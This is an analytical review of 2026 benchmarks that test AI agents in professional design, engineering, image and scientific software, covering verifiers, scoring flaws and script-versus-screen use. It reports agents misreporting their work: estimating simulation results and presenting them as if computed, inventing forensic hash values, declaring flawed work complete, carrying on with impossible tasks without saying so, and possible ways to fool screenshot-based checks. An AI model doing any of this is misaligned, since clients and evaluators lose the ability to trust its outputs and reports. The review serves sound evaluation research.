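Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, released in June, from projects that experts had already completed in their own work. It has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, and 150 of the tasks are public. Each task must use the software that experts in the field "would actually use". According to the team, architects who turn a flat blueprint into a 3D model would typically choose SolidWorks or Rhino over AutoCAD, so the same task in AutoCAD would not qualify, even though AutoCAD is a well-known professional program.

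The expert who submits a task names the program, and engineers set it up on a Windows or Linux virtual machine in Google's cloud. The programs include commercial ones such as SolidWorks, PowerMill (which plans the path of a cutting machine) and Dorico (which sets musical scores). Before each run, a script copies the input files and starts the required software. The agent can type commands, edit files and search the web. It also has 14 tools for screen actions such as clicking, typing and taking a screenshot. In 11.5% of the published task designs, the verifier runs on the same machine, usually because it needs the same software. For example, the verifier for a PowerMill task uses PowerMill to check whether the cutter would hit something.

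The table gives full pass rates for some of the set-ups. The tasks fall into three difficulty groups that overlap slightly. ALE-Claw is a simple harness that the team wrote, and Cursor is a commercial coding tool.

| Model and harness | Easiest group (67 tasks) | One or more tasks per field (55) | Hardest group (38) | All 152 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
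| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0% | 13.2% |
| Grok 4.3 in Grok CLI | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 6.6% |

In the hardest group, 2.6% amounts to one task. But agents earned substantial partial credit. GPT-5.5 in Codex fully passed 38.1% of the easiest tasks but averaged 64.7 points out of 100 on them. Newer models may do better.

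For 34% of the public tasks (about 51), the primary tool is a program with a graphical interface. Yet in most set-ups, only a small share of the agents' actions used a graphical interface, because the agents did much of this work with scripts and commands. This small share is fairly strong evidence that agents avoided graphical interfaces, since each click or screenshot counts as an action, while one script can replace hundreds of clicks. If agents had done a third of the tasks through graphical interfaces, those actions would probably have made up well over a third of the total.

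These figures show which interface an agent used, but not which program. An agent that controls PowerMill through its programming interface uses the intended software without clicking, so in a count of actions it looks the same as an agent that wrote its own script and never used PowerMill. Someone has to read the scripts to tell the two apart.

### Why agents turn to scripts

Sun and colleagues think that agents fall back on improvised scripts because they lack specialised knowledge. They base this on the failures of one set-up, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. A language model read the logs of each failed run and wrote a report on what had gone wrong, and another, GPT-4o, sorted the reports by cause. The team published only percentages. The last column below converts these to counts by assuming 132 failures, the most there could have been, since the agent passed 20 of the 152 tasks. The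 real counts are a little lower because the team left out runs that hit a limit on time or computing resources.

| Cause of failure | Group | Share | Runs, at most about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in domain knowledge | Understanding | 25% | 33 |
| Invented data or results | Understanding | 6% | 8 |
| Wrong strategy | Approach | 30% | 40 |
| Stopped early or left out a deliverable | Approach | 17% | 22 |
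| Output in the wrong format or place | Execution | 10% | 13 |
| Error in code or calculation | Execution | 8% | 11 |
| Trouble operating the screen | Execution | 4% | 5 |

Under Sun and colleagues' own definitions, gaps in domain knowledge account for only 25% of the failures, which contradicts their conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. They based that conclusion on understanding and approach combined, which account for 78%. But GPT-4o was instructed to put a failure under "approach" when the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan, and to use "wrong strategy" only when ignorance was not the reason. Even 25% may be too high, because the test for a knowledge gap was whether a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would avoid most mistakes.

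A higher figure would still not show that agents write scripts because they lack knowledge. To show that, a study would have to find that agents avoid a program more often in fields they know little about, or use it more once they have a written guide to it. The 4% for trouble with the screen doesn't settle the cause either, since agents that rarely use the screen will rarely fail there.

Other explanations fit the same records. In discussing differences between fields, Sun and colleagues suggest that models get far more practice in training with code than with specialised professional work. A model trained that way might write a script even in a field it handles well. The harness may also encourage scripting, because developers built Claude Code and Codex around the command line, and the team added the screen tools for the benchmark. Scripts may also be the sensible choice. In Wei and colleagues'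 comparison, the same model was more than four times as fast with commands as on the screen. Most verifiers check only the finished files, so a script that produces the right file earns full marks.

The team found that scores varied by 16.8 points between models in the same harness, but by only 4.9 or 7.2 points between harnesses with the same model. This doesn't rule out the harness as a cause of the scripts, because the team compared scores, not the agents' choice of tools. The comparison also covered 12 models but at most five harnesses, which may partly explain the wider range between models, since a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. All the harnesses had screen tools added, so the results don't show what a model would do in a harness designed for screen use from the start.

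A better experiment would run the same model in a harness designed for the screen and in one designed for commands, with and without a guide to the program, and record how often the agent uses the program in each case. Until someone does this, we can say only that the model and the harness both matter, because the mix of actions in the team's records changed with each.

### A simulation with estimated results

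In one run that the team describes in detail, an agent navigated a specialist program but submitted numbers that didn't come from it. The task concerns injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. Engineers simulate the process in Moldex3D to decide on the mould and the machine's settings. The agent, again Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, received a file of settings and a prepared project for a mould with four cavities. It had to enter the settings, simulate in Moldex3D how the plastic would fill the mould, pack, cool and warp, and then write the pressures, clamping force, times, volume and weight into a results file.

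The verifier gives a score of 0 if the file is missing, is malformed or contains only empty values. Otherwise it compares each number with a hidden result from the solver, the part of Moldex3D that does the calculation, and accepts a difference of up to 1%. A saved project can earn limited credit when the numbers are poor. The agent set up the simulation correctly but did not reliably take its numbers from finished calculations. It estimated some of them, and it scored 0.476.

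Unless the agent marked its estimates, an engineer can't tell them from the simulated values and has to run the simulation again, even though that score suggests the job is half done. Some estimates might even pass, since an agent could estimate a part's weight to within 1% from its volume and the density of the plastic, without running anything.

Checking whether the agent opened Moldex3D would therefore have missed the problem. The evaluator needs to know whether the numbers came from the solver. One way to check is to confirm that the solver's output files exist, are older than the results file, and contain numbers that agree with it.

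### How checks on software use go wrong

Action logs are the easiest evidence to collect, because the harness already handles every action. They can show whether an agent opened a program and how thoroughly it used it. In another task from *Agents' Last Exam*, the agent had to look at nine chest X-rays in MicroDicom, a viewer for medical images, and decide which of two readers had marked a collapsed area of lung more accurately. It returned complete tables for all nine patients, but the record of the run showed that it examined only a few images in detail, then relied on the coordinates of the marks and rules of thumb. It scored 0.333.

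A crude rule for reading logs can fail an agent that used the software or pass one that did the work without it. An evaluator who counts clicks will fail an agent that controls Excel with a script, while one who checks only that Excel started will pass an agent that opens it and then writes the file in Python.

Logs are also much less useful without screenshots. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026), two language models reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Removing the screenshots changed one model's verdict on 12 runs and the other's on 13. The number of runs they correctly identified as successes fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

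An evaluator can also require the program's own project file along with the result. In an animation task, Sun and colleagues ask for a video and the Blender file used to make it. The verifier renders the Blender file again and compares its movement with the video's, so a video from another source would lose marks. This evidence is weaker for office files, because openpyxl can write an Excel file without Excel.

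Checks on files and program settings can also reject good work. Of the 150 recorded failures that Dong and colleagues reviewed, 15.3% were wrong verdicts. In 16 of them the agent had completed the task, and in another 7 the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. OSWorld's scripts had rejected 8 valid solutions among 57 recorded failures because the agents had reached the goal in a way the scripts did not allow for. If about one in seven failures is really a success, an agent with a score of 60% has actually completed almost 66% of its tasks.

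The true rate of wrong verdicts could be quite different. Two language models and two groups of people independently judged 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. Their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts in this set ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The team reviewed only failures, so the study does not estimate how often bad work passes.

Some tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* explicitly require proof that the agent used the software. In one, the agent has to recreate the sound of an instrument. A language model checks a screenshot for a synthesizer or a music editing program. If neither appears, the agent scores 0 on the task, however good the sound is. The model also looks for signs that someone has worked in the program, such as knobs moved from their starting positions.

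An agent could pass such a check by turning a few knobs, taking the screenshot and then making the sound with a script. In a task to rebuild a game in RPG Maker XP, the model checks the screenshot for an orange, sun-like circle in the corner of the window, which an agent could paste in. The check may also fail good work. When the task is to transcribe an orchestral recording in Dorico, a missing screenshot means a score of 0, even if the notes are correct.

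*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a way to have agents turn programs into test environments, and uses it to create more than 12,000 tasks in 200 programs. Its check is broader, because a language model reviews the whole run. Each task has a list of steps that earn points and an integrity checklist. The checklist requires the agent to use the intended software, to reach the required state through that program's interface and not by editing its data files, and not to exploit anything left over from the test's set-up. An agent that fails any item on the checklist scores 0 for the task.

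The intended software here may itself be a substitute. The team identified about 16,600 programs in American occupations, but only about 3,400 met conditions such as being free and working without an online account. For the rest, the team looked for the closest available alternative of the same type.

In about 3,000 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the reviewing model used the integrity checklist to flag 21 of the runs that had scored above 75 out of 100, or about 1.5% of them. The team found 15 of the flags correct. The other six runs, less than half a percent of the high-scoring runs, would have lost all their points unfairly. The flags don't measure how many shortcuts the reviewing model missed. Agents in these environments act through the mouse and keyboard, and shortcuts may be more common where an agent has direct access to commands and files.

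### Whether a result reached another way should count

Two of the runs that Aggarwal and colleagues correctly flagged received a score of 0 but raise quite different issues. In Autopsy, a program for examining computers in criminal investigations, the agent followed the right steps but made up the hash values in its report, even though the real ones were visible in the program. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file and used to identify it.) In Epi Info, a statistics program for epidemiologists, the agent mistyped a number, so the program displayed a wrong result. The agent then reported the mathematically correct answer, which the program had never shown.

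No client could use a forensic report with invented hashes, whatever the test was for. But the Epi Info run produced a correct answer, and there are good arguments for and against counting it.

Anyone who wants to know what the model can do at its best, such as a safety team, should count a correct answer even if the model didn't use the software it was given. A score of 0 makes the model look weaker than it is.

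The run is a failure, though, if it is judged on how well the model works with the professional's tools. The agent made a mistake in Epi Info and didn't correct it there. The mistake didn't affect the answer because the agent could work it out by other means, which may be impossible in a larger analysis.

A buyer has to consider who will use the result. An investigator may have to explain how she obtained each value, and an engineer who asked for a simulation can't use an estimate instead, even if it happens to be correct. The finance director may not mind how the agent added up September's costs, as long as the workbook still works in October.

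The choice can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 workbooks right, 55 of them in Excel, and model B gets 65 right, only 20 of them in Excel. B leads by 5 points if every correct workbook counts, but A leads by 35 if only those done in Excel count. Publishing both figures lets readers use the one that fits their purpose. If the verifier scores all work done outside Excel as 0, the published results won't show that B got more workbooks right.

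The instruction has to include whichever rule the evaluator chooses. Dong and colleagues recommend that a verifier test exactly what the task states. If the task requires a particular method, a verifier that checks only the result will credit agents for an ability they haven't shown. A hidden check for Excel will fail agents that did everything they were asked if the task leaves the method open.

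An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by removing the agent's other ways to complete the task, as in the matched comparison of screen and commands, where screen agents had no terminal. A pass then shows that the agent can use the program. But few workplaces would impose this restriction, and the evaluator may remove something the task turns out to need.

### What agents do when a necessary tool is missing

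An agent that lacks a necessary tool should say so, instead of handing in something that looks finished. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this with tasks from four existing benchmarks in which agents call tools from a fixed list. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve the original tasks and noted which tools each model used. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools in the three successful runs of a task, the critical tools are those that appear in all of them:

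C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

The team then removed the critical tools from the list, such as the tool for making payments when a task involves a payment. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Two experienced annotators checked 283 of them and, after discussing their disagreements, confirmed that in 94.7% of these no remaining tool could do the job.

Nine models then attempted the tasks, with instructions to first judge whether each was feasible and to stop if a required tool was missing. GPT-5.5 did best but still wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B continued on 73.9%. Models that were good at solving tasks did not always stop when they should have. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 59.6%, but continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. Continuing until the task failed also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping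 early.

The models did worst on τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service conversations, where seven of the nine continued on at least two thirds of the impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is harder to notice when a task unfolds over many steps. This should worry anyone who gives agents desktop programs, because the models in this study had a complete list of tools and were explicitly told to check it, whereas Calc comes with no list of what it can't do. An agent may discover that it can't edit the waterfall chart only after it has changed half the workbook.

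Having one model plan the task and another carry out the plan helped, probably because the planner has to name the tools it needs before the other model uses them. These pairs continued on between 2.6% and 19.6% of the impossible tasks. A low rate is only good if the agents still attempt the tasks they can do, since a system that always stopped would score 0%.

Cheng and colleagues also report that models often completed the "impossible" tasks correctly, but their reported count of these successes can't be right. For every model and benchmark, it equals the number of tasks on which the model continued, which would mean that no model ever continued and then failed. But the same paper gives the average cost of runs in which models continued and then failed.

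The team's reading of individual cases is more informative. In 91 of the 100 supposed successes they examined, the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had seen the public benchmarks, and perhaps the answers, during training. That is plausible, but the models may also have worked out some answers themselves. The annotators had judged only whether another tool could replace the missing one, not whether a model could manage without tools. These runs raise the same question as the Epi Info run, with the added possibility that the model remembered the answer.

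Ordinary scoring gives agents little reason to admit that they are stuck. In the moulding task, an agent that left every value empty would score 0, while each lucky guess would add to its score. To encourage honest reports, an evaluator could include a few tasks that the supplied software can't complete, tell agents that they may declare a task impossible, and give full marks when they do so correctly. For the month-end workbook, this could mean disabling the macro and asking the agent to run it. If the agent then claims to have run the macro, the evaluator should not rely on the agent's reports of which software it used in other runs.

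## Results in professional design, engineering and scientific software

An agent without Excel can often do the same work in Python. It has fewer alternatives when it lacks the software to retouch a photograph, design a gearbox or simulate the load on a bracket. For such work, the client also usually wants a file that a specialist can keep editing. Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents on these kinds of tasks. Some supply the commercial programs that professionals use, while others supply open-source substitutes.

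### Thirteen professional programs on Windows

*ProSoftArena* (2026) has 436 tasks in 13 programs. The programs include Photoshop and Illustrator for design, AutoCAD and SolidWorks for engineering drawings and models, ANSYS for simulating stress and heat, ArcGIS for maps and ChemDraw for molecules. The team kept each program at a fixed version on a virtual Windows 11 machine, because much professional software runs only on Windows or is most stable there. Original software can also be free, like R for statistics and ImageJ for microscope images, which are both on the list.

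Twelve experts wrote the tasks. Agents worked with the mouse and keyboard, and a script then checked the saved file or the program's state. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, was the best agent at each level.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best full pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One function of a program | 252 | 15 seconds | 45.9% |
| A complete job in one program | 164 | 83 seconds | 24.4% |
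| A job across several programs | 10 | 8.4 minutes | 0% |

Another ten tasks, such as designing a logo, are open-ended, and the team visually compared the agents' results with people's work. The agents' designs were often incomplete or shapeless.

The team read 150 failed runs and found that agents often made a bad plan, misunderstood the field or the program, or clicked in the wrong place. Knowledge of the field seems to matter. When the team gave models short notes on the chemistry before tasks in ChemDraw, their success rates rose, and Claude gained most. In the comparison of screen and commands on 440 tasks, instructions that named the menus hardly helped. The two studies used different tasks and models, but agents may need knowledge of chemistry more than help finding menus and buttons.

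The limit on steps may also have held agents back. According to the supplement to *ProSoftArena*, the general-purpose models had to stop after 55 steps in a single-program task and after 100 in a task across several programs. The experts' longest runs took 82 and 109 steps respectively, so a model could pass those tasks only by taking fewer steps than the expert.

Scores also varied widely between fields. Claude passed 53.2% of the single-program jobs in business but only 10.7% in art and design. The team attributes the high business scores mainly to R, which has a simple interface and lets agents do much of the work in scripts. The average over all 13 programs is therefore a poor guide to performance in Photoshop or SolidWorks.

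### Editing images in Photoshop and in open-source programs

*PSBench* (2026) tests agents only on Photoshop, which they operate through its screen. Its 600 tasks come from official tutorials and popular workflows and span three levels of difficulty. A language model scores the results with a separate rubric for each task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *GoldiBench* that the pass rate on tasks that don't involve layers falls from 69.9% at the easy level to 0.0% at the hard level.

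Yang and colleagues also tested the scoring by giving the *PSBench* judge correct edits from 60 tasks, along with versions in which they had applied the change at half or triple strength. Five open models acting as the judge passed 84% of the correct edits, 55% of the half-strength ones and 58% of the triple-strength ones. One task was only to flip a photograph upside down. The triple-strength version had ruined colours, yet 13 of 15 judgements passed it.

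They then gave the hard tasks to a model that generates a new picture from an old one and never opens Photoshop. It passed 86% to 96% of them, depending on the judge, close to the 93% to 97% for the benchmark's own reference results. The agents' 0.0% came from a different set of judges, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the judges alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of the agents' difficulty is probably in operating Photoshop. But the scoring doesn't distinguish an edit made in Photoshop from a new picture that looks right. A client who only wants a nice picture may not care, but one who wants to adjust the edit later can't use the new picture.

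For their own benchmark, Yang and colleagues chose five open-source programs: darktable and RawTherapee for developing photographs, GIMP for general image editing, Inkscape for vector drawings and Blender for 3D scenes. Each of the 500 tasks has a starting image S and a target image T, which the program itself produced from a hidden list of settings. The evaluator reads the agent's settings from its project file, renders the result R again and calculates

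closeness = 1 − ΔE(R, T) / ΔE(S, T)

where ΔE is a standard measure of how different two images' colours look. Doing nothing gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1. The agent passes if closeness is at least 0.75 and ΔE(R, T) is no more than 4. For example, if the starting image is 10 units from the target and the result is 2 units from it, closeness is 0.8 and the agent passes.

Agents attempted each task with three different amounts of information. They either wrote a list of settings for the program to apply or used its on-screen interface. The on-screen version covers fewer tasks, so the two columns aren't a matched comparison.

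| What the agent knows | Best pass rate, written settings | Best pass rate, screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target's tools and their values | 99–100% | 99% |
| The target image and the tools | 19% | 33% |
| The target image only | 13% | 18% |

The best models could operate these programs but couldn't judge how strongly to apply each tool to the picture. Working on screen, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 99% of the tasks when it was given the values for each tool and 14% when it was given only the tools. Claude and the other closed model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could render and revise their written settings up to four times, but they almost always stopped after one render. Their pass rates more than doubled when the researchers made them compare the result with the target.

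Photoshop would probably not help these models much with such tasks, because they would still have to judge the amount. Many weaker models, by contrast, often failed on the screen even when given the exact values, so a program with a simpler or more familiar screen might help them.

### One edit in two programs

A non-destructive edit can brighten a photograph while keeping the original picture intact, so a client can change or remove the adjustment later.

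In Photoshop, an adjustment layer changes how the picture below it looks without altering the picture itself. Adobe added a Light Adjustment Layer in August 2026, with controls for exposure, contrast, highlights, shadows, whites and blacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Adobe expands Photoshop with beta AI assisted editor*). An agent can add this layer, set the exposure and save the document. The client can then open the document and switch the layer off or change the exposure.

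The agent has no such layer to add in darktable. It sets the exposure for the whole photograph, and darktable saves the setting in a sidecar, a small separate XMP file. Yang and colleagues collected real edits from a forum where people share a raw photograph with its sidecar. Anyone with darktable can load the two files and continue the work.

| | Photoshop | darktable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step | Add a Light Adjustment Layer and set its exposure | Set the photograph's exposure |
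| Where the program keeps the edit | In a layer of the Photoshop document | In a sidecar file beside the photograph |
| What the client needs to change it | The document and Photoshop | The photograph, its sidecar and darktable |
| What an ordinary exported picture contains | The brightened pixels | The brightened pixels |

For a client who only wants a picture for a website, only the bottom row matters, and either program will do. A client who works in Photoshop and asked for a layer can't use darktable's sidecar. The agent could send a picture exported from darktable instead, but the client would then have no exposure setting to change.

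The same value may brighten the picture by different amounts in Photoshop and darktable, so the evaluator should compare the pictures as well as the settings. Comparing only the pictures would accept work from either program, but also a flat picture with no adjustable edit. Checking for a Photoshop layer would fail every darktable file, even if the client never intended to use Photoshop.

A verifier can depend on the original software in less obvious ways. One task in *ProSoftArena* asks the agent to draw a triangle in an SVG file, a common format for vector drawings, that is already open in Illustrator. When the agent finishes, the test software saves the file and a script checks it for a "polygon" element with three corners. SVG can also store a triangle as a "path", which is how Inkscape normally saves polygons. An evaluator who replaced Illustrator with Inkscape but kept the script could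 therefore fail a correct triangle and blame the agent or Inkscape.

### Engineering in FreeCAD

*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on mechanical engineering tasks using only FreeCAD. Of the 200 tasks, 140 involve sketches or single parts, and the rest include assemblies, machining, simulation and technical drawings. Agents see screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. Scripts then open the saved files and check dimensions, constraints and, in many cases, how the agent built the model. A constraint is a rule that still holds when someone edits the sketch, such as two lines staying parallel.

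The best of seven agents passed 35 tasks (17.5%), while experts passed 87.0%. Weaker agents often failed to produce a valid file, while stronger ones produced models with the wrong dimensions, structure or construction steps. In one task, several agents made something that looked like the required triangular prism but failed because of how they had built it or because its geometry was wrong.

Dong, Liu and colleagues chose FreeCAD because evaluators can redistribute it and run it locally, it has a graphical interface, scripts can prepare and check tasks, and its files stay editable. These are good reasons for running a test in FreeCAD, but they don't show that an agent would do equally well in SolidWorks.

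They also argue that using the screen is part of an engineer's work. An engineer looks at the model to find the relevant edge, selects it and sees how a change affects the parts around it. A script that already names the edge skips the work of finding it. This is a reasonable argument for testing agents on the screen if they will work alongside engineers, but a weaker one for a firm that sends out a complete specification and wants a finished part back.

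FreeCAD can be original or substitute software, depending on how someone uses the score. The tasks came partly from FreeCAD's own functions and partly from general tutorials and common design work. FreeCAD is the original software for an engineer who uses it, but a substitute when someone uses the 17.5% score to predict results at a firm that uses SolidWorks.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests agents in 11 programs on Ubuntu, including Blender and the video editor Kdenlive. Its tasks come from each program's official documentation and from tutorials, so Kdenlive is the original software for the Kdenlive tasks, not a substitute for a commercial video editor. The benchmark has 386 ordinary tasks and 152 interactive ones, in which a simulated user adds or changes instructions along the way. Agents use the screen, and scripts check the final state. Kimi K2.6 scored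 highest on the ordinary tasks, with 33.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the interactive ones, with 27.6%.

Long jobs were the main weakness, and agents rarely asked the user for missing information. Agents were also inconsistent. On a sample of the ordinary tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed 28.7% in one attempt and 45.6% in at least one of six attempts. The share it passed in every attempt fell as the number of attempts grew.

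### Scientific and clinical software

The science tasks in *ProSoftArena* use programs such as ChemDraw, ImageJ and ArcGIS. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 19.2% of the single-program tasks there. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a later benchmark that tests agents on scientific software, the strongest agent scored about 70% on average and about 40% on the hardest set. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ, so it is unclear how much.

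Clinical software is harder to supply because hospitals can't give evaluators a working system containing patients' records. MedCUA-Bench, by Yu and colleagues (2026), uses clinical programs rebuilt from manuals and open-source systems. In their survey of benchmarks, Dong and colleagues group MedCUA-Bench with those that check whether the agent completed the task, left connected systems in the correct state and avoided errors with clinical consequences.

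Those checks are valuable, but the score still depends on how closely the copies match the real software. A manual describes what a program should do and may leave out what happens when a nurse enters a dose in the wrong unit or two people edit a record at once. The Lark simulator that relied on documentation alone did little better than guessing. Documentation for clinical software may be better, and builders can copy the real behaviour of an open-source system. Even so, a hospital should compare the copy with its own system before relying on a score.

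### When agents choose the software

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes both original and open-source programs in one benchmark. Its 1,301 tasks use 26 programs, including the originals AutoCAD, SolidWorks, ANSYS and the building-design program Revit, and the open-source FreeCAD, LibreCAD, Blender and the circuit-board program KiCad. Agents work through the screen in some tasks and through commands in others. Scripts check the geometry, connections or simulation results, and give partial credit in tasks that ask for the best possible design.

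The team ran seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Every model did better with commands than on the screen. In 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs, the agent declared the work complete although it contained errors. On the screen, agents more often ran out of turns.

In some tasks the agent has to choose a suitable program from three on the machine. The benchmark has four such sets:

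- ANSYS, Abaqus and AutoCAD
- OrCAD, Altium Designer and OpenSCAD
- Revit, Archicad and Abaqus
- FreeCAD, LibreCAD and KiCad

These sets mostly test whether an agent can avoid an unsuitable program. ANSYS and Abaqus can both simulate the load on a bracket, whereas AutoCAD is mainly for drawing it. None of the sets offers a commercial program alongside its open-source equivalent, so the results can't show whether agents would prefer SolidWorks or FreeCAD.

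Claude Opus 5 passed 7 of the 28 tasks in the test that required agents to choose a program, and the seven models together passed 20 of 196 runs, or about 10%. Gao and colleagues compared these scores with those for the same models, software and interfaces on tasks where the program was fixed. Agents scored only 30% as high when they had to choose. The individual tasks differed, however, so some of the gap may exist because the tasks that required a choice were harder.

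Gao and colleagues report how often agents succeeded but not how often they chose each program. A failed agent may have chosen the wrong program, or it may have chosen well and then set the wrong load. A clear recommendation in the instructions would fix the first problem but wouldn't teach the agent to use ANSYS. The team could separate the two problems by publishing the pass rate for each program chosen.

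In ten further tasks, the agent starts with no engineering software and can install any that runs on its Ubuntu machine, which rules out Windows programs such as SolidWorks. The models passed 34 of the 70 runs, or 48.6%. Each task has a counterpart in which the agent must use KiCad, OpenSCAD, FreeCAD and Blender in a fixed order. Four of these counterparts were also tested, and all 28 runs failed, while 13 of the 28 runs on the matching free-choice tasks passed.

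Gao and colleagues conclude that passing files between programs is the main obstacle, but the free version also requires far fewer files. It requires one file with the finished assembly, whereas the fixed version requires 18, including a log of the programs used. For one task, a mount for a circuit board, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed the fixed version because its log was 478 bytes long and the minimum was 500. When it could choose its software, it completed the mount with scripts in FreeCAD, as did Qwen3.8 Max. The 13 successes therefore reflect both the freedom to choose software and the smaller number of required files. A version that fixed the programs but required only the final file would separate the two effects.

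### Why the scores can't show what the original is worth

Claude 4 Sonnet passed 17.5% of the single-program tasks in technology and engineering in *ProSoftArena*, where the programs include AutoCAD, SolidWorks and ANSYS. The best agent in *CADWorld*, which uses only FreeCAD, also scored 17.5%. These scores don't establish that SolidWorks and FreeCAD are equally hard for agents, because the two benchmarks differ in almost every other way too.

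| Benchmark | Software | Tasks | Interface | Verifier | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ProSoftArena* | 13 professional programs, mostly commercial | 436 | Screen | Scripts | 24.4% on single-program jobs |
| *PSBench* | Photoshop | 600 | Screen | Language model with a rubric | 69.9% easy, 0.0% hard, without layers |
| *GoldiBench* | Five open-source programs | 500 | Screen or written settings | Comparison with a known target | 33% with only the tools named |
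| *CADWorld* | FreeCAD | 200 | Screen | Scripts | 17.5% |
| *DeskCraft* | 11 programs on Ubuntu | 538 | Screen | Scripts | 33.8% on ordinary tasks |
| *EngiWorld* | 26 commercial and open-source programs | 1,301, of which 306 in the main test | Screen or commands | Scripts, with some partial credit | 44.7 out of 100 |

Several of the benchmarks show that scores can vary widely even when the software stays the same. In *ProSoftArena*, GPT-5 passed 28.9% of the simplest tasks from screenshots alone and 45.1% when it also received a list of the controls on the screen. In *EngiWorld*, scores on the same 306 tasks ranged from 16.7 for the weakest model to 44.7 for the strongest. In *GoldiBench*, leaving the values out of the instructions lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the screen by 85 points. Any of these effects is large enough to create or hide a difference between two programs.

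Even comparing the commercial and open-source programs within *EngiWorld* would not isolate the effect of the software. The models and the general method of checking are the same, but each program has its own tasks. The operating systems also differ, since all the open-source programs run on Ubuntu and all the commercial ones except the circuit-board program EAGLE run on Windows. A lower score in SolidWorks could come from SolidWorks, from Windows or from harder parts to model.

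None of these six benchmarks tests the same agent on the same tasks in both an original program and its open-source equivalent. *EngiWorld* comes closest with its tasks for ANSYS and Abaqus, where one verifier can accept work from either program. The team tested the verifier on 80 valid solutions made in the alternative program, and it accepted all of them. Both programs are commercial, and these were test solutions rather than agents' work, but the result shows that a shared verifier is possible.

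A shared verifier for SolidWorks and FreeCAD would have to handle their different project files. Both programs can export STEP, a common format for exchanging 3D models, so a script could compare the finished shapes. But a STEP file doesn't normally preserve the sketches and constraints that an engineer needs to edit the part, and the stronger agents in *CADWorld* often got these wrong. Comparing only STEP files could therefore show no difference between the programs even if agents produced much more usable parts in one.

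The evaluator could add a small test of whether the project can still be edited. After each run, an engineer would open the project in the program the agent used, change one dimension, such as the width of a bracket, and export the part again. If the holes should stay centred, a script can check whether they do. The evaluator can use the same test for both programs, even if they store the sketch differently.

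## Reading a result when the tools have changed: the Remote Labor Index

The best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 automated 2.5% of the benchmark's freelance projects, and the best in July 2026 automated 15.8%. The July agents used newer models, but they also had more time, more money to spend and a second agent to criticise their work. These other changes may account for some of the rise, so the two scores alone don't show how much of it came from the models.

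### The projects and the judging

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some from other professionals. After checking and cleaning, they had 240 projects, each with a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

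The automation rate is the share of projects on which judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Judges look at both deliverables in a web viewer and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. They don't use detailed rubrics, because the team found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Three judges vote on each project, and in October they took 11.4 minutes on average.

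The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Better evidence comes from the team, which reviewed every pass and found no wrongly rejected work when it rechecked 50 random comparisons. But a sample of 50 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the judges wrongly rejected less than 5.8% of the work, and that limit is more than twice the best score in October.

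The index also covers only some kinds of freelance work, so the automation rate isn't the share of all freelance work that agents can do. It excludes jobs that need a team or contact with the client. It also excludes most writing jobs, partly because AI could already do many of them. Brand and Burnham add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that agents could take over whole professions.

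### What the professionals used

Mazeika and colleagues don't list the programs the freelancers worked in, but the file formats give some clues. The team often had to extend the viewer for new kinds of project files, and the viewer now opens the formats of Photoshop, AutoCAD, Revit, SketchUp and Rhino. The team also converted Illustrator files to layered PDFs. Other programs can write some of these formats, so the freelancers may not have used all the programs named here.

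The team dropped a project if the viewer couldn't display its files and they couldn't convert the files to a format it could display. There is no list of the excluded file types. This rule made the projects most closely tied to specialised software the most likely to be dropped, so the benchmark probably understates how much an agent loses by not having that software.

The viewer affects the agents' work too. Agents receive a list of the formats it supports, which doesn't include Blender's or FreeCAD's own format. An agent that builds a part in FreeCAD therefore has good reason to export it to a listed format, and the judge may then see only the exported shape. The viewer opens Photoshop files but has limited support for complex layer effects.

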